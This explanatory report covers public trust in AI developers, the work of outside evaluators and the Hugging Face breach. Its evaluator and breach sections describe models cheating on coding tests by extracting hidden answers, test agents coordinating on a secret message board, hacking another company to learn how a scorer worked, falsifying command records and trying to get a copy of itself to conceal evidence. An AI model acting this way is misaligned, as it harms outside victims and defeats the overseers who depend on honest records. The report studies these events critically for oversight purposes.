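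Voters in the Veleonis poll were willing to name companies they trusted in other areas. More than half chose Google for online search, and 34% chose Apple for phone privacy, but the most popular choice for responsible AI was Google with 10%. It makes sense that fewer had a favourite for AI, since people can judge a search engine from daily use but can't see how carefully a company develops AI. Veleonis sells advice on public opinion, which gives it a commercial reason to publicise a shortage of trust.

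In the histories of aircraft and fallout, people lost trust after visible failures. Polls show no clear shift in Americans' views of AI around the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in the spring. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. That rise could be chance, because if each poll had a margin of error of 3 points, the margin for the difference between them would be about 4 points. These questions are about AI's effects, so asking about company leaders before and after an incident would be a better way to find out whether incidents reduce trust in them.

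### Government

Most Americans also doubt that their government will regulate AI well. WHIO reports that the non-partisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found 67% sceptical that the government would regulate AI effectively. In the Veleonis poll, 83% of voters did not trust Congress to regulate it responsibly. About four in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither main party on AI.

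Yet many people want the government to have more power over AI. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* reports a June 2026 poll in which 80% of respondents favoured letting the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. 49% thought the government should generally have the final say when it and AI companies disagree about safety, while 16% would leave the decision to the companies.

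Those answers are compatible, since someone can want the police to investigate a burglary without expecting them to catch the burglar. But a government with public support for overruling a company may still find that few people believe it when it says a model is safe.

The Pew figures also suggest that people's confidence depends partly on who is in office. In 2024, with a Democratic president, 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with a Republican president, 74% did. Among Republicans the share fell from 70% to 61%. If both groups had judged the regulators' competence by the same standard, we would expect them to move in the same direction. The shift may be rational, because a new president can change what regulators try to do, and voters may reasonably trust officials who share their aims. But it means a poll about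 trust in "the government" is weak evidence of whether people have noticed how good its technical staff are.

### Scientists

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans about AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general between 2023 and 2025. They published the results in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, and ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* gives the scores. On this five-point scale, higher scores are more favourable:

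| | AI scientists | Climate scientists | Scientists in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56–3.60 |
| Sharing the public's values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19–3.22 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.26–2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85–2.93 |

Politics explains little of the distrust of AI scientists. Political ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in people's views of climate scientists, but only 2–7% for AI scientists. A general dislike of science doesn't explain it either, since people in the same country rated scientists in general well above AI scientists. Cologna and colleagues (2025) also found moderately high trust in scientists overall in a survey of 68 countries. AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, so many people may accept that these scientists are clever but doubt that they can control what they make.

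A survey by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, seems to show the opposite. In *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 69% of people included AI researchers and international bodies among the sources they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. The difference may come from whom people had in mind. The survey specified researchers at universities and non-profits, and people could compare them with AI companies, whereas someone asked about "AI scientists" may picture those companies' staff. If so, people care a good deal about who employs an expert, which is one of the things Goldman advises novices to consider.

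In 2025 Pew compared the views of more than 5,000 American adults with those of about 1,000 AI experts. Wiblin, who interviewed Pew's Eileen Yam about the results, reports that 56% of the public and 25% of the experts were highly concerned about AI causing job losses. The experts were much more willing than the public to trust AI with important decisions (51% against 13%). But both groups doubted that either the government or the companies would regulate AI properly.

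The public does not simply defer to AI experts, since it is less optimistic about AI than they are. It may have good reasons. People who build AI for a living stand to gain from it, and knowing how a model works doesn't make someone an authority on how job losses affect a town. The experts also seem to have misjudged how often Americans interact with AI. Nearly 80% of them thought Americans do so several times a day or more, while only 27% of Americans said they did. Some of that gap may be the public's mistake, since people don't always notice when they are using AI.

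The agreement about regulation is harder to dismiss as public ignorance or expert self-interest. However, both groups had probably seen much of the same news about the same institutions, so their opinions are not fully independent.

### Independent testers

Large majorities supported independent checks on AI safety in three polls. When Gallup asked in 2025 who should test the safety of AI systems before release, 72% chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves (respondents could choose more than one). In the June 2026 Verasight poll, 89% supported requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

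Support for independent testing of AI extends beyond the United States. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body, commissioned a poll in nine countries. In every country, most people agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI, from 59% in Japan to 76% in the UK and Singapore. AI has advanced a lot since then, so these figures may have changed.

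These respondents all said they wanted a verifier, but that doesn't mean they would believe one. Suppose the evaluator METR reports that a new model is safe enough to release. A voter who told Gallup that independent experts should do the testing might welcome the report, or she might conclude that METR is too close to the industry. None of these polls named METR or any other tester, so we can't tell from them which reaction is more common.

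The word "independent" is also vague. Gujarat's pollution auditors worked for outside firms, but the factories chose and paid them, and their reports were badly wrong. People who support independent review may have a stricter arrangement in mind. Pollsters could ask whether people would still support the review if the company chose and paid the reviewer. The answer would be more useful to someone designing an audit system than another large majority for independence.

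Quinnipiac's question is better than most because it mentions a drawback, slower development, and people agree more readily to a policy that seems to have none. But many of its respondents may have seen slower development as a reason to support the standards. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of people said that slowing AI down would be a good thing, and only 13% said it would be bad. A harder test would be to ask whether people would still support the standards if AI products became more expensive.

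### Experiments with labels and proofs

Polls record what people say would reassure them, which experiments can then test. In one survey of investors who had used robo-advisers (programs that invest people's money for them), about 71% said designations or certifications were very important when choosing a financial adviser. In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), most comments on whether AI labels would build trust were positive, although some interviewees worried that the technical measures would overwhelm or bore ordinary users. One wanted a central body in charge so that companies could not all invent their own labels.

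Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested whether assurances really increase trust. They asked 520 people online to imagine that they had inherited money and were deciding how much to hand over to an adviser. The participants were in four groups:

- One group had a robo-adviser and heard nothing about its quality.
- Another heard that a reliable agency had certified the robo-adviser's processes as unbiased.
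- A third heard that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the robo-adviser would take their preferences into account.
- The last had a certified human adviser.

The proof is a much stronger assurance than a test. A tester can try a robo-adviser on a thousand cautious customers and find that it offers each of them a low-risk portfolio, but it might still offer the next one a risky portfolio. A proof can cover every possible customer. If people's trust followed the strength of the assurance, they should have trusted the robo-adviser with a proof most and the one with no assurance least.

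The assurances made almost no difference to trust. The median investment was higher with the proven robo-adviser (€65,000 against €50,000), but Tausch and colleagues present this as a description of their sample rather than a firm result. The experiment could also have missed a modest effect. If the groups were of equal size, each had 130 people, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if it was at least a third of a standard deviation.

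Other studies of labels have had mixed results. Tausch and colleagues cite one from 2024 that found no effect of AI certification labels, and others in which seals on shopping websites increased trust. One explanation is that a label increases trust only when people start out suspicious of the product. Another is that people don't understand what the label means. Most investors, for example, can't understand a mathematical proof any better than the software it describes, so they have to take somebody's word for both.

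The participants then learned whether their imaginary investment had succeeded or failed, and this changed their trust substantially. One result is weak evidence, since even an excellent adviser's investment can fail in a bad year. Participants therefore reacted strongly to weak evidence after mostly ignoring the proof, which was stronger evidence. However, the proof did not guarantee a profit, so someone who cared only about returns had some excuse for ignoring it. People who react to AI in the same way may be too reassured by each year without a catastrophe.

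*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports an experiment with a more representative sample. In March and April 2024, 1,491 American adults read three short news items about advances in language, medicine and dating. Some read about AI, such as an algorithm that detects cervical cancer from images, and others read about scientific advances that did not involve AI. On average, people trusted the AI advances less. The gap was smallest in medicine and largest in dating, where the AI item was about chatbots that people treat as partners. But the two groups read about different discoveries, so some of the gap may reflect differences other than the use of AI. A fairer comparison would describe the same cancer test to everyone and tell only half of them that it uses AI.

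Neither experiment can show whether people's trust in verifiers is calibrated, because neither varied how good the verifier was. Tausch and colleagues varied the kind of assurance, but the certifying agency was always "reliable". To study calibration, researchers could invent a strict agency, with 2% of its approved products later failing, and a lenient one, with 20% failing. Some participants would see these records, and others would see only the agencies' labels. If those who saw the records trusted the strict agency's products much more than the lenient one's, that would show that people can use a track record when they have one. If they trusted both agencies equally, a lenient certifier would gain as much from its label as a strict one.

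Even a good result would show only what people do with clear figures. A hospital or a voter reading about AI doesn't get such figures, and often has to choose between experts who disagree. The closest evidence is still the laboratory game with students, in which buyers traded less often after being cheated.

### Why people use what they say they distrust

OpenAI cited 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide in September 2026. Most of these polls cover only Americans, who also use AI heavily. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of adults said they used chatbots and 24% used them every day. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports on an earlier Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults. The share using AI for research had risen from 37% to 51% in about a year, but only 21% trusted AI-generated information most of the time or almost always,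 about the same as a year before.

If 74% of adults distrust AI leaders and 49% use chatbots, at least 23% of adults do both (74 + 49 − 100). That is nearly half of all chatbot users, and the true figure is probably higher.

Some people use AI for advice even though they trust experts more, partly because of cost. The Korea Times' *Some use AI for financial guidance but few trust it* (2026) describes a Gallup poll of 5,075 adults, conducted with the financial firm Edward Jones. About eight in ten had at least some confidence in financial advisers, compared with three in ten for AI. But of those who had sought advice in the past year, only about a third had gone to an adviser, while a fifth had used AI and 73% had done their own research on the internet. Advisers can be expensive, and asking a chatbot costs little or nothing. Edward Jones sells financial advice, so the finding that people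 trust advisers probably suits it, but the finding that only a third used one does not.

People also choose what to use AI for. Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026) reports that only 7% of adults rely on AI a great deal or a fair amount for news. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% ask chatbots about the elections. In a survey of 3,488 adults, Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, found most people open to AI doing various medical and administrative jobs, but largely on condition that a human reviews its work. For tasks like diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with the use of AI and 30% were comfortable.

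People also use AI for high-stakes questions. In a May 2026 poll by the health research organisation KFF, 29% of Americans said they used AI at least monthly for health information, up from 17% in 2024. Most of these users (56%) were confident that they could tell what was true. The pollsters did not test whether they could, and a wrong answer about a drug can sound as plausible as a right one.

Many users may also judge the product separately from the company. Someone can find that a chatbot drafts good letters and still think its maker would hide a safety problem.

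Some people use AI without really choosing to. About 60% of adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*. In the same article, adults under 30 are the most likely age group both to use chatbots (66%) and to expect AI to harm society (48%), so experience with AI doesn't reliably make people like it. In the June 2026 survey behind Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, a worry that even much better chatbots might not ease.

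The polls don't show how much each explanation contributes. Pollsters could learn more by asking users what they last asked a chatbot, whether they checked the answer, and what they would have done without it.

### Limits of asking people

Small changes in a question can produce very different answers. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause in advanced AI development until it is proven safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options a year later, only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% preferred to slow down. Many people may support a pause when asked about it alone but prefer something milder when offered it. A campaigner could quote either figure accurately and still give a misleading impression of what the public wants.

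People may also not know enough to have a settled opinion. In a June 2026 survey of 3,152 adults, Gallup found that 68% described themselves as very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% the year before. But someone who uses a chatbot every day may feel knowledgeable without having heard of a system card or an outside evaluator.

Most importantly, we can't learn from a poll whether the people being rated deserve trust. The 74% who distrust AI leaders might be right, but we would need to examine the leaders' conduct to find out. If those leaders became more honest, most of the public couldn't tell, and the next poll might have much the same results.

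## Who checks frontier AI developers and what the checks can establish

Most people in the polls wanted independent experts to test AI systems. A few organisations already do this for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. Several other people have usually decided what to include from the findings before they reach the hospital's committee or the voter.

The developer's own staff test a model first, during training and before release, and summarise the results in a system card. The developer may also let an outside evaluator or a government institute test the model, sometimes for only a few days. These outside testers publish their own report or contribute a few paragraphs to the system card. Journalists then choose which findings to report to the public.

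According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments use only public information and products that anyone can try. When developers do share confidential information, they usually write a one-off contract, and the public rarely sees its terms. A reader who learns that an evaluator "tested the model" therefore can't tell how long the testing took or whether the evaluator saw the developer's records or only used the chatbot.

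### Who pays the evaluators and what they get to see

METR is a non-profit that depends on donations. It takes no payment from developers for its assessments but accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, has received charitable grants and also markets a monitoring tool called Watcher. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Department of Commerce.

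It is unclear whether donations can pay for all the checking that people now want. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, as saying that evaluators need "a viable business model". The obvious customers are the developers, but if they paid, evaluators would have the same conflict of interest that spoiled the pollution audits in Gujarat.

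All four organisations have needed developers' consent to test unreleased models. They can test a model without asking permission if its developer lets anyone download it, as the American institute has done with Chinese models.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each agreed to give METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so that it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

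Evaluators don't always control what they publish. The British institute publishes only some of its results and holds back sensitive ones. METR has to negotiate with each developer over confidential material. Its reviews can still change what a developer tells the public. After METR criticised part of Anthropic's February risk report, Anthropic planned changes. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences.

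Evaluators have also declined to draw some conclusions readers might expect. The British institute has said since its early days that it does not aim to designate any system as safe. When it tested OpenAI's o1 model with the American institute in 2024, the two called their findings preliminary because time and resources were limited. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes a passed test weaker evidence. For this reason, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

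If the hospital reads in a system card that one of these organisations tested the model, it shouldn't assume that the organisation approved the model. The organisation may have run a few tests and reached no overall view.

### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

In June 2026 METR (2026) reported on its attempt to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. A time horizon describes how hard a task a model can do. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it might finish them in minutes. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the figure doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

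METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, and the model cheated on some of them. In one, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result of the evaluation depended heavily on how METR chose to score the cheating.

For example, suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It solves three without cheating, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if cheating counts as success. If METR excludes the five tasks with cheating, the rate is three out of five, or 60%, but five tasks are too few to show much.

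These were METR's actual estimates:

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The top of the middle range, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

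Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so a lay reader who saw only that figure might conclude that the model was unremarkable. But 11 hours may be too low, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, and 270 hours is probably too high, because it might have failed others. The reader can't use these figures to rank the model against its rivals, and Transformer's headline is a better summary than any of them.

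The reader can learn more from the cheating itself, which METR detected more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. This finding doesn't depend on how METR scored the tasks, though METR cautions that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Even so, a hospital that asked such a model to reduce the number of incomplete patient records would be wise to check that it had completed the records and not just marked them complete.

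METR also concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. METR could not base this conclusion on the time horizon, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. A reader who accepts the conclusion is therefore partly trusting OpenAI.

METR found some of the misbehaviour reassuring because the model had misbehaved fairly openly, OpenAI's monitoring had caught it, and OpenAI had told METR. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. METR also said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

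This argument is weaker than it looks, because a monitor that catches clumsy misbehavior may still miss careful misbehavior. METR had some reason to consider that possibility, since in some of the incidents OpenAI shared, the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR acknowledged that ordinary pre-release tests can't settle the question and that an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

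OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that they could rely on. Under such terms, the public might never hear about an alarming finding, which makes a favourable report weaker evidence than it would be if the developer had no such right.

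### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators found and, in unusual detail, what OpenAI let them see.

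OpenAI first invited the three investigators for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity.

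They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. But they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the model mainly responsible, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, although they considered these agents much less reliable than human researchers. They used GPT-5.6 Sol for this, a model that had taken part in the breach. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts its share of the activity at roughly 5%.

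OpenAI had already disclosed that the agents used a secret message board. The investigators worked out that about 1,200 agents used it and about 700 joined the attack, and they explained why the attack happened. OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the flaw. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they thought it would check their transcripts and disqualify them. OpenAI's version of the test did not actually include that check.

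The investigators also found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified part of the record to show a different command from the one they had run. These were small experiments, and the falsifications seemed aimed much more at fooling the automated scorer than at fooling people. But anyone investigating an AI incident relies on such records, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed more skilful falsification.

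OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the same day. It explains why OpenAI's safeguards failed and how the company intended to prevent another breach. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI's 37-page report covers events from before the attack to the days that followed, while the outsiders' 91-page account concentrates on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's report covers much more of what the company had done but quotes far less of what the agents wrote.

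But readers can't treat the outsiders' report as confirmation of OpenAI's. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. They had agreed to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including one they added at OpenAI's request. They did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether its planned remedies were adequate, or whether the agents had done similar things before. OpenAI also used the investigators' findings in its own report, so any agreement between the two reports is only partly independent evidence.

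OpenAI paid the investigators no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it let them quote only 30 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

They also acknowledge that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. But refusing payment removes only part of METR's conflict of interest, because it still needs developers to invite it again.

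### When the tests themselves went wrong

The Hugging Face breach happened during a test of how well AI models can hack. Testers have to let a model try, sometimes without its usual safeguards, so they need to isolate it from outside systems. OpenAI failed to do that and, according to Fortune, did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible.

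On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, also during tests. The earliest of these tests took place in April, Anadolu Agency reported, and a malicious software package that one model published ran on 15 systems.

Some of the mistakes may have come from a firm that developers had hired to make testing more rigorous. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to its earlier coverage naming Irregular, an AI testing company, as the source of misconfigurations that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If several developers rely on one testing company, its mistake can affect all of them.

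The victim noticed the Hugging Face incident, while Anthropic looked for its own and chose to publish what it found. Outside evaluators were not the first to report either one. ITPro describes a wave of similar admissions after the Hugging Face breach, including one about an Australian government website. Developers had apparently either missed these incidents or not disclosed them. A developer that has reported no incidents may therefore be careful, or it may not have looked for any.

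The public may learn more in court, because a court can order a company to hand over records, which METR can't do. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so an evaluator who tested only finished products would never have seen it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the breach to argue that evaluators should work inside the companies while models are still in training. Apollo also points out that many risks depend on what the staff do, such as whether they monitor every use of a model and how they respond to a warning, which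 an evaluator can't learn by testing the model.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in outside evaluators on these terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members, who can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate.

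OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, each with its own task:

- Apollo will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control, and ask whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model earns rewards for good results. It also expects to test OpenAI's monitoring.
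- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment.
- Goodfire will study what models compute internally during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Of the four, Goodfire is the hardest to think of as a verifier. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but argues that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

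Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to agreed topics. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to, although Apollo can suggest others. If any other employee approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

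OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo can't find this in the records and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can't publish it. But Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

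That last right is valuable because it lets readers see where the gaps are, though not what is in them. OpenAI might decline to confirm a claim because it is embarrassing or because the engineer was wrong.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees. None of them can read the company's internal chat, where they might see staff discussing problems nobody had thought to mention. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

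Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputes Balesni's account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but Balesni also says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are, even evaluators with generous access will hear less from them.

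Anthropic's arrangement looks stronger on paper, mainly because METR has wider access and Anthropic has no veto. Both programmes are too new to have a track record. A better sign will be whether either company lets an evaluator publish findings the company would rather keep private, and then keeps working with that evaluator.

### What is promised, what is law and what has happened

| Measure | Legal force | Position in December 2026 |
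|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | None, a company promise | METR has been at work since October |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | None, a company promise | OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations for limited pilots |
| Outside auditors under the White House accord | None, a voluntary accord | Companies signed in September |
| European Union's AI Act | Law | The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August |
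| Illinois' SB 315 | State legislation | Outside audits start in 2028 |

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the leading American developers pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Such an auditor could be a team with access like METR's at Anthropic, or a consultant who reads a few documents. CNBC points out that nobody has settled who will pay the auditors, what they will see or whom they will report to. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November programme as meeting its commitments under the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise. When a company says it has kept its promise, voters therefore need to know which promise it means.

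The European Commission can check a developer without being invited. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can't get rid of these experts by declining to work with them again, as it could with METR.

However, the European law's reporting duty did not cover the Hugging Face breach. Developers of the riskiest general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, this duty begins only when a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI never put its prototype on the market. The companies' promises do cover models in training, which Apollo and METR will examine, but a company can withdraw its promise.

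Illinois' audits could combine legal force with an outside auditor, but not until 2028, which is a long wait given how quickly AI changes. If the arrangement lasts, METR will have worked inside Anthropic for more than a year by then, and the auditors could learn from its experience.

California legislators have proposed a public register of AI auditors. A hospital could use it to find out who carried out an audit, but an entry in the register would not show that the auditor's methods work. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, with government-approved standards, to check the auditors themselves. Its model would be the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. Such a body could withdraw a careless auditor's accreditation and read the contracts between auditors and developers, which the public rarely sees.

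## How much to rely on an AI safety claim

A hospital or a voter can now read system cards and a few outside reports on AI models, but must still decide how much to believe. Goldman advised novices to judge experts by their arguments, interests and track records, by how many other experts agree with them, and by how others rate them. This advice works better for a claim that a filter blocks requests about weapons than for a claim about the chance of a catastrophe, on which experts disagree widely.

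### How far the experts disagree

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate", but International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him saying "nobody knows how to estimate it".

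Answers in surveys of larger groups vary widely. The table below uses a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which covers 59 attendees of a summit on threats to humanity's future.

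| Who answered | What they estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent, severe loss of power | 5% |
| Expert panel, May–June 2026 | AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent loss of power from any cause, before 2100 | 25% |

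Some of the gap arises because the two groups were asked different questions. If humans permanently lost control to AI but nobody died, that would count under the safety leaders' question but not under the expert panel's. People who answer the same question also disagree. The safety leaders' answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

Discussion does not necessarily lead experts to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people who disagreed about AI risk discussed their differences. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other's view.

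Experts may also give different figures because they expect AI to advance at different speeds. Suppose two experts both accept the panel's medians of 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is not. If one thinks rapid progress is 80% likely and the other thinks it is 20% likely, their overall estimates will be 8.4% and 3.6%.

A layperson can sometimes see that an expert's objection leaves room for an answer, even without being able to say who is right. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines an AI much smarter than today's tricking a person into building a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies that making a virus involves so many delicate steps that it would probably fail. Xing has a good point about viruses, but Larsen could answer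 that a much smarter AI would make fewer mistakes.

The surveys show that concern is not confined to a few activists, because the AI researchers who answered were not chosen for being worried. A voter still cannot learn from the surveys how large the risk is. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that the organisers of the 2023 survey randomly assigned people different wordings of the question, and that the median answer was 5% or 10% for each wording.

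### Who counts as an expert

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many machine learning experts knew little about the main ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew the least were the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or perhaps only worried people bother to learn them. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the risk beforehand was between 40% and 60%, far above the AI researchers' 5%, probably in part because worried people chose to attend.

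A survey of safety specialists may overstate how worried well-informed people are, while a survey of all AI researchers includes many who have hardly studied safety. Winning a prize for inventing a way to train AI models is weak evidence that someone can judge whether a company's monitoring would catch a deceptive model. A less famous person who has tested such monitoring may be a better guide to that claim.

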